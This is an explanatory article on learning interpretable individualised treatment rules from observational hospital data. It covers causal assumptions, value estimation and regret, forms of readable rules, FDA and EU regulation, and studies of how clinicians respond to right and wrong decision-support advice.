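# Interpretable treatment rules learned from observational data

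## From patient records to a treatment rule

A treatment rule, also called a policy or an individualised treatment rule, is a function that takes a patient's characteristics and returns a treatment. "Give the drug to patients under 60 with severe symptoms" is a treatment rule, and so is a neural network that turns two hundred laboratory values into a yes or a no. Researchers learn these rules from data on past patients, often from records that hospitals keep for their own purposes, and look for the rule that would give the best average outcome if doctors followed it for everyone. Some of the resulting rules are impossible for clinicians to read. Much of the research on interpretable treatment rules concerns how much worse patients' outcomes would be if doctors accepted only rules that clinicians can read line by line.

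Heart failure is a typical case. Some patients hospitalised with acute heart failure develop kidney injury during their stay, and their doctors must then choose a dose of diuretics, the drugs that drain excess fluid. A high dose relieves the congestion, while a lower one protects the blood supply to the organs. Doctors have no clear guideline for choosing between them. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) used records of 2,157 such stays at one large medical centre to try to learn which patients do better on which dose.

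### Two outcomes, one of them missing

X denotes the patient characteristics known when the doctor chooses a treatment, T denotes the treatment (1 for treated, 0 for untreated), and Y denotes the outcome, coded so that higher is better. In the heart-failure study, X contains about 200 measurements, T = 1 means keeping or raising the diuretic dose, and Y is how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has returned to its level at admission.

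Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome under treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. Only one of them ever happens. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, explain this with mobile stroke units, ambulances equipped to diagnose and treat a stroke at the scene. A patient whom such a unit picks up has an outcome under that care. The outcome the same patient would have had in an ordinary ambulance is missing for good. So nobody can look up one patient's gain from treatment, and researchers aim instead at the average gain among patients with the same characteristics, the conditional average treatment effect or CATE:

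$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned at random, so the treated patients resemble the untreated ones, and each group shows what would have happened to everybody under its treatment. The investigators also know the propensity, e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment, because they set it. Hospital records are observational data, in which doctors, dispatchers and patients chose the treatment, often for reasons that also affect the outcome. Churilov and colleagues suggest that a caller who describes the symptoms well may be more likely to get the mobile unit. If such callers also tend to have milder strokes, the mobile unit will look better than it is. A shared cause of the treatment and the outcome is called a confounder. With records, researchers have to estimate the propensity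 from the data and make three assumptions.

### Three assumptions and how they fail

The first is consistency: the outcome in the record equals the potential outcome under the treatment in the record, Y = Y(T). This sounds like a tautology until one label covers two treatments. In the heart-failure data, the arm called "increase" mixes patients whose doctors raised the dose with patients whose doctors left it alone. Gutman and colleagues concede that this is a violation, and defend the grouping on the ground that both choices put relief of congestion first. That is fair as a description of intent. But a doctor whom the rule tells to "increase" still has two options, with no separate estimate for either. (They list the problem under a companion assumption, which also requires that one patient's treatment leave other patients' outcomes alone. Treatment of contagious disease can break that part.)

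Overlap, the second assumption, requires that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment, 0 < e(x) < 1. Stroke care routinely violates it. As Churilov and colleagues point out, patients do not get clot-dissolving drugs after 24 hours, or mechanical removal of a clot when no large vessel is blocked, so the records cannot show what either treatment would have done for them. *Evaluating and improving real-world evidence with Targeted Learning* describes data in which nobody in some age groups had received ritodrine, a drug for premature labour. Clear guidelines worsen the problem because they lead doctors to act alike, and records are most informative where doctors disagree.

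The usual remedy is to drop the patients whose treatment was close to certain. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, compared the drugs that doctors add to norepinephrine, the standard first drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. They removed 620 of 3,035 patients because the estimated probability of at least one of the strategies was below 0.01 or above 0.99. Their findings do not cover these patients, who made up about a fifth of the total.

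The third assumption, no unmeasured confounding, is the one that most often worries critics. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes:

$$\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp T \mid X$$

The septic-shock data show how misleading a raw comparison can be. In-hospital mortality was 53.8% among patients who got vasopressin on top of norepinephrine and 38.1% among those who got norepinephrine alone. But doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is already getting worse, and the vasopressin group's median dose of blood-pressure drugs at baseline was more than twice the other group's. After adjusting for 24 baseline characteristics, Zhang and colleagues estimated that adding vasopressin changed 14-day hospital mortality by +1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.8 to +5.5. Most of the raw gap came from differences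 between the patients in the two groups. Adjustment can account only for recorded characteristics, so if doctors also reacted to a patient's colour or breathing and nobody recorded it, some of the bias remains.

Randomisation makes the assumption of no hidden confounding true. Zhao, Laber and colleagues (2019) state in *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data* that nobody can verify it in observational data. A larger sample does not reduce the bias from a hidden confounder. Gutman and colleagues could only ask the clinicians what they consider when they set the dose, and check that the hospital's system records all of it. They argue that people weigh only a few factors at a time, which limits what could be hidden, though they grant that some factors may be unconscious. Although the assumption cannot be tested, sensitivity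 analysis can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

### Value, and two kinds of regret

Write π for a treatment rule, with π(x) = 1 if it treats a patient with characteristics x and 0 if it does not. The value of the rule is the average outcome if everyone in the population got the treatment it assigns:

$$V(\pi) = E[\,Y(\pi(X))\,] = E[\,Y(0)\,] + E[\,\pi(X)\,\tau(X)\,]$$

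The second form follows because treating a patient adds τ(x) on average and not treating adds nothing. It also gives the best rule, π*, which treats a patient exactly when τ(x) is above zero, or above the cost of treatment if there is one. Value is an average, so a rule with a high value may still harm some of the patients it treats.

A learning method never searches all rules. It searches a rule class Π, such as all decision trees of depth two, or all weighted sums of characteristics with a cut-off. Regret is the value of the best rule minus the value of the learned rule, and the word "best" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the best of all rules or the best rule in the class. The two regrets differ by a fixed amount:

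$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \Big[V(\pi^*) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when the class does not contain π*. The second is the estimation error, or regret against the best rule in the class, and it comes from choosing a rule using limited and noisy data.

The best rule in a restricted class can do much worse than the best of all rules, as an invented example shows. Let Y be survival, and take four groups of equal size: young or old patients, with or without kidney disease. Suppose the treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in young patients without kidney disease and in old patients with it, and lowers survival by 10 points in the other two groups. The best of all rules treats only the two groups that benefit, and saves five more patients in every hundred than treating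 nobody. Now consider only rules based on a single yes-or-no question, about either age or kidney disease. Treating only the young helps half of them and harms the other half, so overall survival is the same as if nobody were treated. The same is true of every other rule in this class. A method could therefore have zero regret against the best rule in the class and still save five fewer patients in every hundred than the best of all rules.

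Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, measure regret against the best rule in the class, and their guarantees cover only this regret. *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) also aims at the best rule in a class fixed beforehand. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, instead measure regret against the best of all rules. A small regret means something very different under each definition, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one each paper uses.

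The sign of the outcome also needs checking, because Tschernutter and colleagues code outcomes so that lower is better. Their best rule therefore has the lowest value, and their regret, as they write it, is zero or negative. Reversing the sign of the outcome makes their results follow the same convention as everyone else's without changing the size of the regret.

### Three ways to estimate value

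A rule's value depends on potential outcomes that nobody observed, so researchers have to estimate it. The three standard ways of doing so all rely on the assumptions above.

One is to model the outcome. Fit a function $\hat\mu_t(x)$ that predicts the outcome of a patient with characteristics x under treatment t, then average the predictions under the treatments that the rule would assign:

$$\hat V_{\text{outcome}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\mu_{\pi(X_i)}(X_i)$$

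If the model is wrong about some group of patients, the estimate inherits the error.

Propensity weighting does without an outcome model. It keeps only the patients whose actual treatment agrees with the rule, and weights each by the inverse of the probability of getting that treatment. Write $\hat p_t(x)$ for the estimated probability that a patient with characteristics x receives treatment t, so that $\hat p_1(x) = \hat e(x)$:

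$$\hat V_{\text{weight}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1\{T_i = \pi(X_i)\}\; Y_i}{\hat p_{T_i}(X_i)}$$

A treated patient who had a one-in-four chance of being treated counts four times, representing that patient and three similar patients who went untreated. The estimate's weakness is high variance, because it discards every patient whose treatment differed from the one the rule assigns, and a few patients with large weights can dominate the rest.

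The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat\mu_{\pi(X_i)}(X_i) + \frac{1\{T_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{\hat p_{\pi(X_i)}(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{\pi(X_i)}(X_i)\big)\right]$$

If the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero whatever the weights. If the propensities are right, the average weighted error estimates the outcome model's average bias, and adding it to the model's estimate removes that bias. The combined estimate therefore converges on the true value when either model is correct, which is why it is called doubly robust. It may not do so when both are wrong, and it does not correct for unmeasured confounding.

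Gutman and colleagues tested the two estimators that use propensities in a simulation. They kept the real patients and treatments but simulated the outcomes, so they knew every rule's true value. For most rules, both estimates were close to the true value. The exception was a rule that followed the majority vote of several models. With signs reversed so that higher is better, its true value was 0.339. The doubly robust estimate was 0.372, but propensity weighting gave 0.795, far above the 0.524 of the best possible rule in that simulation. These averages cover only six simulated rounds, but such a large overestimate is a reason to be cautious about using propensity weighting alone.

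With all three estimators, a rule will look better than it is when evaluated on the same patients used to choose it. Researchers therefore report held-out value, which is estimated on patients whose data were not used to choose the rule.

### The score of a single patient

The same construction gives each patient a doubly robust score, an estimate of that patient's gain from treatment:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{T_i - \hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1 - \hat e(X_i))}\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{T_i}(X_i)\big)$$

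Suppose a patient with a propensity of 0.25 received the treatment and survived, so T = 1 and Y = 1. The outcome model predicts a survival probability of 0.6 with treatment and 0.5 without, a gain of 0.1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and for a treated patient the fraction in front of it reduces to 1/0.25, so the score is 0.1 + 0.4/0.25 = 1.7. If the patient had died, the score would have been 0.1 − 0.6/0.25 = −2.3. Neither score is a possible treatment effect, because treatment cannot raise or lower a survival probability by more than 1.

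The scores make sense only together. Imagine 200 patients with exactly these characteristics, whose treatments and deaths fall out just as the two models predict:

| Treatment received | Outcome | Patients | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Survived | 30 | 1.70 |
| Treated | Died | 20 | −2.30 |
| Untreated | Survived | 75 | −0.57 |
| Untreated | Died | 75 | 0.77 |

The average score over all 200 patients is 0.1, the correct effect. Now suppose the outcome model is wrong, and treated patients actually survive with probability 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.6. Then 35 of the 50 treated patients live, and the average score rises to 0.2, which is the true effect even though the model still predicts 0.1.

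The online tutorial *Policy Learning I* warns against simply treating each patient whose own score is positive. As the table shows, the sign of a score reflects little more than whether the patient did well on the treatment they received. This shortcut would repeat every treatment that a survivor received and reverse every one that preceded a death, even though nothing in the records distinguishes the 200 people.

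### Learning a rule as a classification problem

With a score for each patient, the search for a good rule becomes a search for the rule in the class that collects the most score:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(2\pi(X_i) - 1\big)\,\hat\Gamma_i$$

The factor 2π(X) − 1 is +1 when the rule assigns treatment and −1 when it does not. The sign of each score is a label ("treat" or "do not treat"), and its size is a weight. The rule gains the weight if it agrees with the patient's label and loses it otherwise. The total is therefore the sum of all the weights minus twice the weight of the patients on whom rule and label disagree. As Athey and Wager note, maximising estimated value is the same task as minimising weighted classification errors, for which computer scientists have been building tools for decades.

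In the example, 105 patients are labeled "treat", with a total weight of 108.5, and 95 are labeled "do not treat", with a total weight of 88.5. All 200 have identical characteristics, so any rule must give them the same treatment. The weighted error is 88.5 if they are treated and 108.5 if they are not. The method therefore treats them, which is correct, even though nearly half of the labels disagree with that decision. In ordinary classification, the true labels are known because someone can, for example, look at a photograph and see that it shows a cat, but here, as *Statistical Methods for Establishing Personalized Treatment Rules in Oncology* points out, nobody observes any patient's true label.

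An older version of the reduction, outcome-weighted learning, uses the treatment each patient actually received as the label. *Contrast weighted learning for robust optimal treatment rule estimation* gives the weight as the outcome divided by the probability of that treatment. Patients who did well on a treatment they were unlikely to receive therefore influence the rule most. The method dates from 2012 and is still used. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) applies it to large networks pretrained on tabular data.

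Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, distinguish indirect from direct methods. An indirect method fits an outcome model and treats whenever the model predicts a gain, so the rule is as complex as the model. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. A linear outcome model yields a readable linear rule, but if the model is wrong, that rule may not approach even the best linear rule. A flexible model avoids this problem but may yield a rule that is impossible to interpret. A direct method searches a chosen class of rules for the one with the highest estimated value. Its main attraction for readable rules is that it separates the model from the rule, so the models used to estimate value can be opaque while the clinician's rule can be a tree with just three questions.

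A weighted count of errors jumps as the rule changes, and finding its exact optimum is computationally hard. Many methods replace the count with a smoother function that is easier to optimise. Athey and Wager caution that their guarantees cover only methods that solve the original problem exactly.

### Why nobody can read regret off the records

Researchers can use estimated value to compare two known rules, such as a learned rule and doctors' current practice. Calculating regret against the best of all rules requires the value of π*, and π* depends on the true τ(x) for every kind of patient, which remains unknown even when treatment is randomised. Tschernutter and colleagues applied their method to 1,056 patients from a randomised HIV trial but did not report regret because they did not have the true values.

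Using a flexible estimated rule in place of π* will tend to understate a readable rule's regret, because the estimated rule also makes mistakes and its true value cannot exceed that of π*.

Sampling noise adds to the problem, as the simulated trial in *Policy Learning I* shows. The tutorial gives the formula that generates its outcomes, which implies that the best possible rule has a value of 0.125. Yet its estimate for a learned tree of depth two, based on 500 held-out patients with randomised treatment, is 0.157 with a standard error of 0.013. Since no rule can have a true value above 0.125, the excess is due to chance. Hospital records don't come with such a formula, so an analyst using them couldn't check an estimate this way.

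## What makes a rule interpretable to clinicians, and whether it helps them

Researchers mean different things when they call a treatment rule interpretable. Tschernutter and colleagues borrow a broad definition, under which a rule is interpretable if people can explain its decisions in terms they understand. They add that clinicians need to know which treatment the rule chooses for which patients. A decision tree with two questions satisfies the definition. A neural network that prints a chart beside each recommendation arguably does too, but a clinician learns much less about the network from its charts than about the tree from reading it.

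### Four meanings of the word

Some rules can be read as a whole, while others come only with explanations for one patient at a time. Someone who has read the whole rule knows in advance whom it will treat and can notice, for example, that it gives a drug only to men. An explanation of a single recommendation doesn't reveal that. If a box rule has hundreds of clauses, nobody will read them all, but software can still display the clause that a treated patient matched, as Tschernutter and colleagues suggest. This works less well for untreated patients, because the full explanation is that they matched none of the hundreds of clauses.

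Rules also differ in where their explanation comes from. A treatment tree is interpretable by construction because the tree itself is the explanation. Researchers can instead learn a flexible rule first and describe it afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. A common description is a feature-importance chart, which lists the characteristics that most influenced a recommendation. The chart comes from a separate calculation, so it can misdescribe the rule. A doctor can seldom tell, even from an accurate chart, how the patient would have to differ for the recommendation to change.

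Clinicians may also want a rule short enough to apply by hand. Trees are a readable form of rule, but a tree of depth twenty can have a million leaves. Tschernutter and colleagues let the user cap the number of clauses or set a penalty for each one. In their HIV example, the outcome is the rise in a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A penalty of 25 means that the user would accept an average rise that is 25 cells per cubic millimetre smaller to make the rule one clause shorter.

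Finally, a doctor may follow every step of a rule and still be unable to judge whether it makes medical sense, often because its inputs are unfamiliar. Doctors have no views, for example, about membership in the fourth group that a clustering algorithm produced. When the inputs are familiar, such as age or kidney function, a doctor can compare the rule with existing medical knowledge and might object that a drug it recommends for older patients has severe side effects at that age.

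### One decision in four forms

Suppose that a drug helps patients with severe symptoms, provided that they are under 60 or have healthy kidneys. The four readable forms that recur in this literature can all express this decision:

| Form | The decision |
|---|---|
| Treatment tree | Are the symptoms severe? If no, do not treat. If yes, is the patient under 60? If yes, treat. If no, are the kidneys healthy? If yes, treat; if no, do not treat. |
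| Decision list | If the symptoms are mild, do not treat. Otherwise, if the patient is under 60, treat. Otherwise, if the kidneys are healthy, treat. Otherwise, do not treat. |
| Box rule | Treat if (severe symptoms AND under 60) OR (severe symptoms AND healthy kidneys). Otherwise, do not treat. |
| Eligibility score | Severe symptoms: 2 points. Under 60: 1 point. Healthy kidneys: 1 point. Treat at 3 points or more. |

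All four give every patient the same treatment, but a doctor reads them differently. With the tree or the list, the doctor can stop as soon as the symptoms turn out to be mild. But each clause in the list applies only if all the earlier ones failed, so someone who read "if the kidneys are healthy, treat" on its own would treat patients with mild symptoms by mistake. The clauses of the box rule can be read correctly on their own and in any order, but this requires some repetition.

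The score shows at a glance how much each characteristic counts, but the reader has to do the sums to find out who gets the drug. This is easy with whole points, but learned scores tend to have weights like 0.0262 per year of age, for which most people would want a calculator. A score of this kind also cannot represent the earlier four-group example, in which the treatment helped young patients without kidney disease and old patients with it. In a sum, being young always moves the total in the same direction, whether or not the patient has kidney disease. The other three forms can easily represent that example.

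### Ten practitioners and an HIV rule

Tschernutter and colleagues asked practitioners to rate three of these forms, using rules learned from a randomised HIV trial, AIDS Clinical Trials Group study 175 (ACTG 175). The trial, published in 1996, assigned 2,139 patients to one of four treatments. The rules concern the 1,056 patients who received zidovudine alone or with zalcitabine. Neither treatment is standard for HIV today. The rules could use 12 characteristics recorded before treatment, and the outcome was the rise in CD4 count after 20 weeks.

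The practitioners saw this box rule. It gives the combination to anyone who meets every condition in at least one row, and zidovudine alone to everyone else. The Karnofsky score is a 0-to-100 rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, and CD8 cells are another kind of immune cell.

| Clause | Age | Weight (kg) | CD4 count | Karnofsky score | CD8 count | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
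| 1 | 13–62 | 47.8–87.09 | 122–411 | 90–100 | 116–2130 | none |
| 2 | 25–54 | 49.44–111.13 | 437–771 | 80–100 | 1059–2739 | no drug abuse, no haemophilia |
| 3 | 23–40 | 52.39–83.0 | 450–630 | 90–100 | 370–978 | none |
| 4 | 17–43 | 92.7–149.0 | 143–770 | 80–100 | 418–3190 | none |
| 5 | 31–66 | 81.8–89.81 | 415–663 | 90–100 | 752–2248 | no drug abuse |

The rule has five clauses and 28 conditions, 25 of which are intervals with two end points each. Checking one patient against it is tedious but simple, while working out what it does overall is much harder. For example, a 35-year-old who weighs 70 kg, with a Karnofsky score of 100, a CD8 count of 900 and a CD4 count of 400, matches clause 1 and gets the combination. If the CD4 count is 420 instead, the patient matches no clause and gets zidovudine alone. At 460, the patient matches clause 3 and again gets the combination.

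It's hard to think of a medical reason for this. A more likely cause is that the algorithm draws the edges of its boxes at the values of patients who happened to be in the trial. A clinician can discover the oddity from the printed rule, whereas it would have been hidden in a neural network. But finding it means tracing a patient through all five rows several times, and the survey did not include that task.

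Eight doctors and two pharmacists in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland answered the questionnaire. They rated the interpretability of the box rule, a score and a tree from 0 ("black box") to 10 ("fully transparent"), with 5 as neutral. Nine rated the box rule above neutral, and nine would consider using recommendations in that form. The one who would not was a hospital doctor who had rated the box rule's interpretability at 9, and so presumably objected to something other than its readability. The practitioners slightly preferred trees.

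The questionnaire's wording favoured the new method. Respondents first read an explanation of why black boxes are a problem and a statement that the existing scores and trees have no theoretical guarantees of accuracy. They were asked whether they would use the box rule but not whether they would use the scores or trees, so their willingness to use each method can't be compared. Nobody had to apply a rule to a patient, predict its output or find a mistake in it. The answers therefore show that ten people felt they could read the rule, but not that they understood it.

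### What regulators ask for

Regulators care less about the form of a rule than about whether a clinician can check what it recommends. In the United States, this helps decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress amended the law in December 2016 to exclude some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must meet several criteria. The last, as reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the makers intend health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when treating an individual patient. If software for clinicians fails any of the criteria, the FDA regulates it as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical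 Practice* (2026).

The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version issued three weeks earlier, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To meet the review criterion, the agency recommends that makers state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to another law firm, Frier Levitt. A company could write all of this about a neural network, so the criterion doesn't require a readable rule, although showing a tree on the screen would presumably make the basis of a recommendation much easier to review.

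Another change in the guidance helps treatment rules of every kind. To be exempt, software previously had to offer a list of options, but a treatment rule returns only one. The FDA now will not regulate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA holds that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. So even a two-question tree for septic shock might well be a regulated device, while a much longer rule for choosing an antidepressant might not. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

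The European Union regulates such software through both its AI Act and its medical device law. Article 13 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, override them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Like the American test, these articles don't require a particular kind of model. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses in Annex III, so this right will not cover most treatment rules sold as medical devices.

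Makers of medical devices don't have to meet these duties yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, sets their start date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. Manufacturers had been unsure whether AI in medical devices would fall under the high-risk regime at all. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 confirmed that it would. In the final text, lawmakers moved only machinery out of the relevant part of the list.

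### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice when they see the reasons

Both regimes assume that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will rely on it less when it is wrong. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this assumption on antidepressant choice. They showed 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, 17 short descriptions of patients with depression. Five came without advice, and the other 12 came with recommendations that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five specialists had already rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

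| Advice shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct (all explanation types together) | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with an empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong, with four features of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong, with experts' prescribing heuristics | 0.327 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve accuracy, even though the simulated model alone would have scored 0.667. Wrong advice lowered accuracy, most of all when it came with a short, easily read list of features from the patient's history, the kind of explanation that many real systems offer. That was the only significant fall when Jacobs and colleagues compared each type of explanation with no advice. They found no significant differences between the types, so the experiment doesn't prove that the features made wrong advice more harmful, but it also gives no sign that they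 helped anyone reject that advice.

The heuristics connect the advice to medical knowledge. For instance, a doctor might read that sedating drugs suit patients with insomnia. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was highest with the heuristics, at 0.327, but the differences are too small to draw conclusions from.

A larger experiment on diagnosis gave a similar result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. Some clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction.

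Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model added 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss remained even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed outright that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

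Doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations and 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% of the unsafe ones if we include cases in which they asked for a senior opinion.

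The explanations on the screen probably contributed little to this. Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't look more at the explanations when a recommendation was unsafe. Since every physician had explanations available, the experiment cannot show how many unsafe recommendations they would have caught without them. Festor and colleagues also defined "unsafe" as extreme over- or underdosing, which they acknowledge may have inflated the rate at which physicians stopped unsafe recommendations. A trained doctor can immediately see that a dose is wildly wrong but not that an antidepressant is second-rate, which may be why the psychiatrists fared so much worse.

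Nobody knows the right answer for most treatment decisions in intensive care, so researchers have to measure how much advice changes doctors' decisions rather than whether it improves them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 86 intensive care doctors, who each prescribed fluids and vasopressors for 16 patient cases shown on a computer. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a model that learned sepsis treatment from hospital records. Doctors who saw its recommended dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with doctors who saw no advice. Those who also saw a feature-importance explanation shifted theirs by 85 ml per hour. For vasopressors, the two shifts were the same.

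The doctors also rated how useful they found the explanations, and the averages were close to 2 out of 5. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by asking clinicians about them. That is a problem for the HIV survey, which relies entirely on such ratings.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the same model and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose patients for whom the model disagreed with what most doctors had done in similar cases. The clinicians saw the first patient without advice, the second with a bare recommendation, the third with a feature-importance chart and the fourth with a ranking of alternative treatments. They rated the model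 as more useful with the chart than without it, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in all three conditions with advice. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation chose the same treatment 33% of the time.

The recordings help explain why a single agreement rate changed so little. Half of the clinicians did what the researchers called negotiating. They accepted the fluids but refused the vasopressor, or accepted the plan but delayed part of it by an hour or two. Seven ignored the advice throughout. Three either accepted a recommendation completely or overruled it, depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted some part of every recommendation. This matters for treatment rules because a rule's estimated value assumes that doctors follow it. If half of them follow only part of it, patients receive a mixture of treatments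 whose value nobody has estimated.

Some clinicians did use the chart to challenge the model. One could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should lead to fluids and not vasopressors, and rejected the advice. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and attaches a treatment to each. The chart explained only why the patient belonged to a particular group, so it could not show the doctor why the model attached that treatment to the group. A treatment tree would at least have shown which measurements led to the treatment, but not why they did.

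Newer work on medical images fits the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

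The main exception is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which compares a model with several kinds of explanation to the Centor score, a short, readable checklist that doctors already use for sore throats. Accuracy improved, but the model's advice was always correct, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. Clinicians also recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of patients without strep throat when they saw which features had contributed to the prediction, compared with 30% when they saw the Centor score.

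Explanations added afterwards mostly do not protect clinicians from wrong advice. It is still unknown whether readable rules do, because none of the experiments that involved wrong advice gave clinicians a complete rule to read. The nearest evidence comes from lay people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see a simple formula were better at predicting the model's output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, perhaps because the formula gave them too much to attend to. Clinicians judging a treatment they know well may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a readable rule protects its users.

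### Readable models or validated ones

The best-known case for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it describes, because it would then be the same function and nobody would need the original. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful characteristics, many quite different models tend to predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be readable. Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs as well.

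In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London replies in effect that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful tests of a system's performance serve patients better, and that insisting on explanations could reduce accuracy. Doctors may also mistake the associations in a readable model for causes.

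In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) agree with Rudin that explanations of single predictions are unreliable. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced a prediction, but not whether the model used that part sensibly, and doctors tend to assume the model relied on whatever they would have looked for themselves. The three disagree with Rudin about what to use instead. They recommend rigorous validation, and would keep explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

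Clinicians' views seem closer to London's. Participants in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted rigorous evidence that the system improves outcomes before they would trust it. Doctors surveyed by Nagendran and colleagues rated the importance of evidence from randomised trials at 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence at 3.01. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) likewise found that a model's uptake depends more on experts' assessment of its clinical performance and users' prior attitudes than on the design of its explanations.

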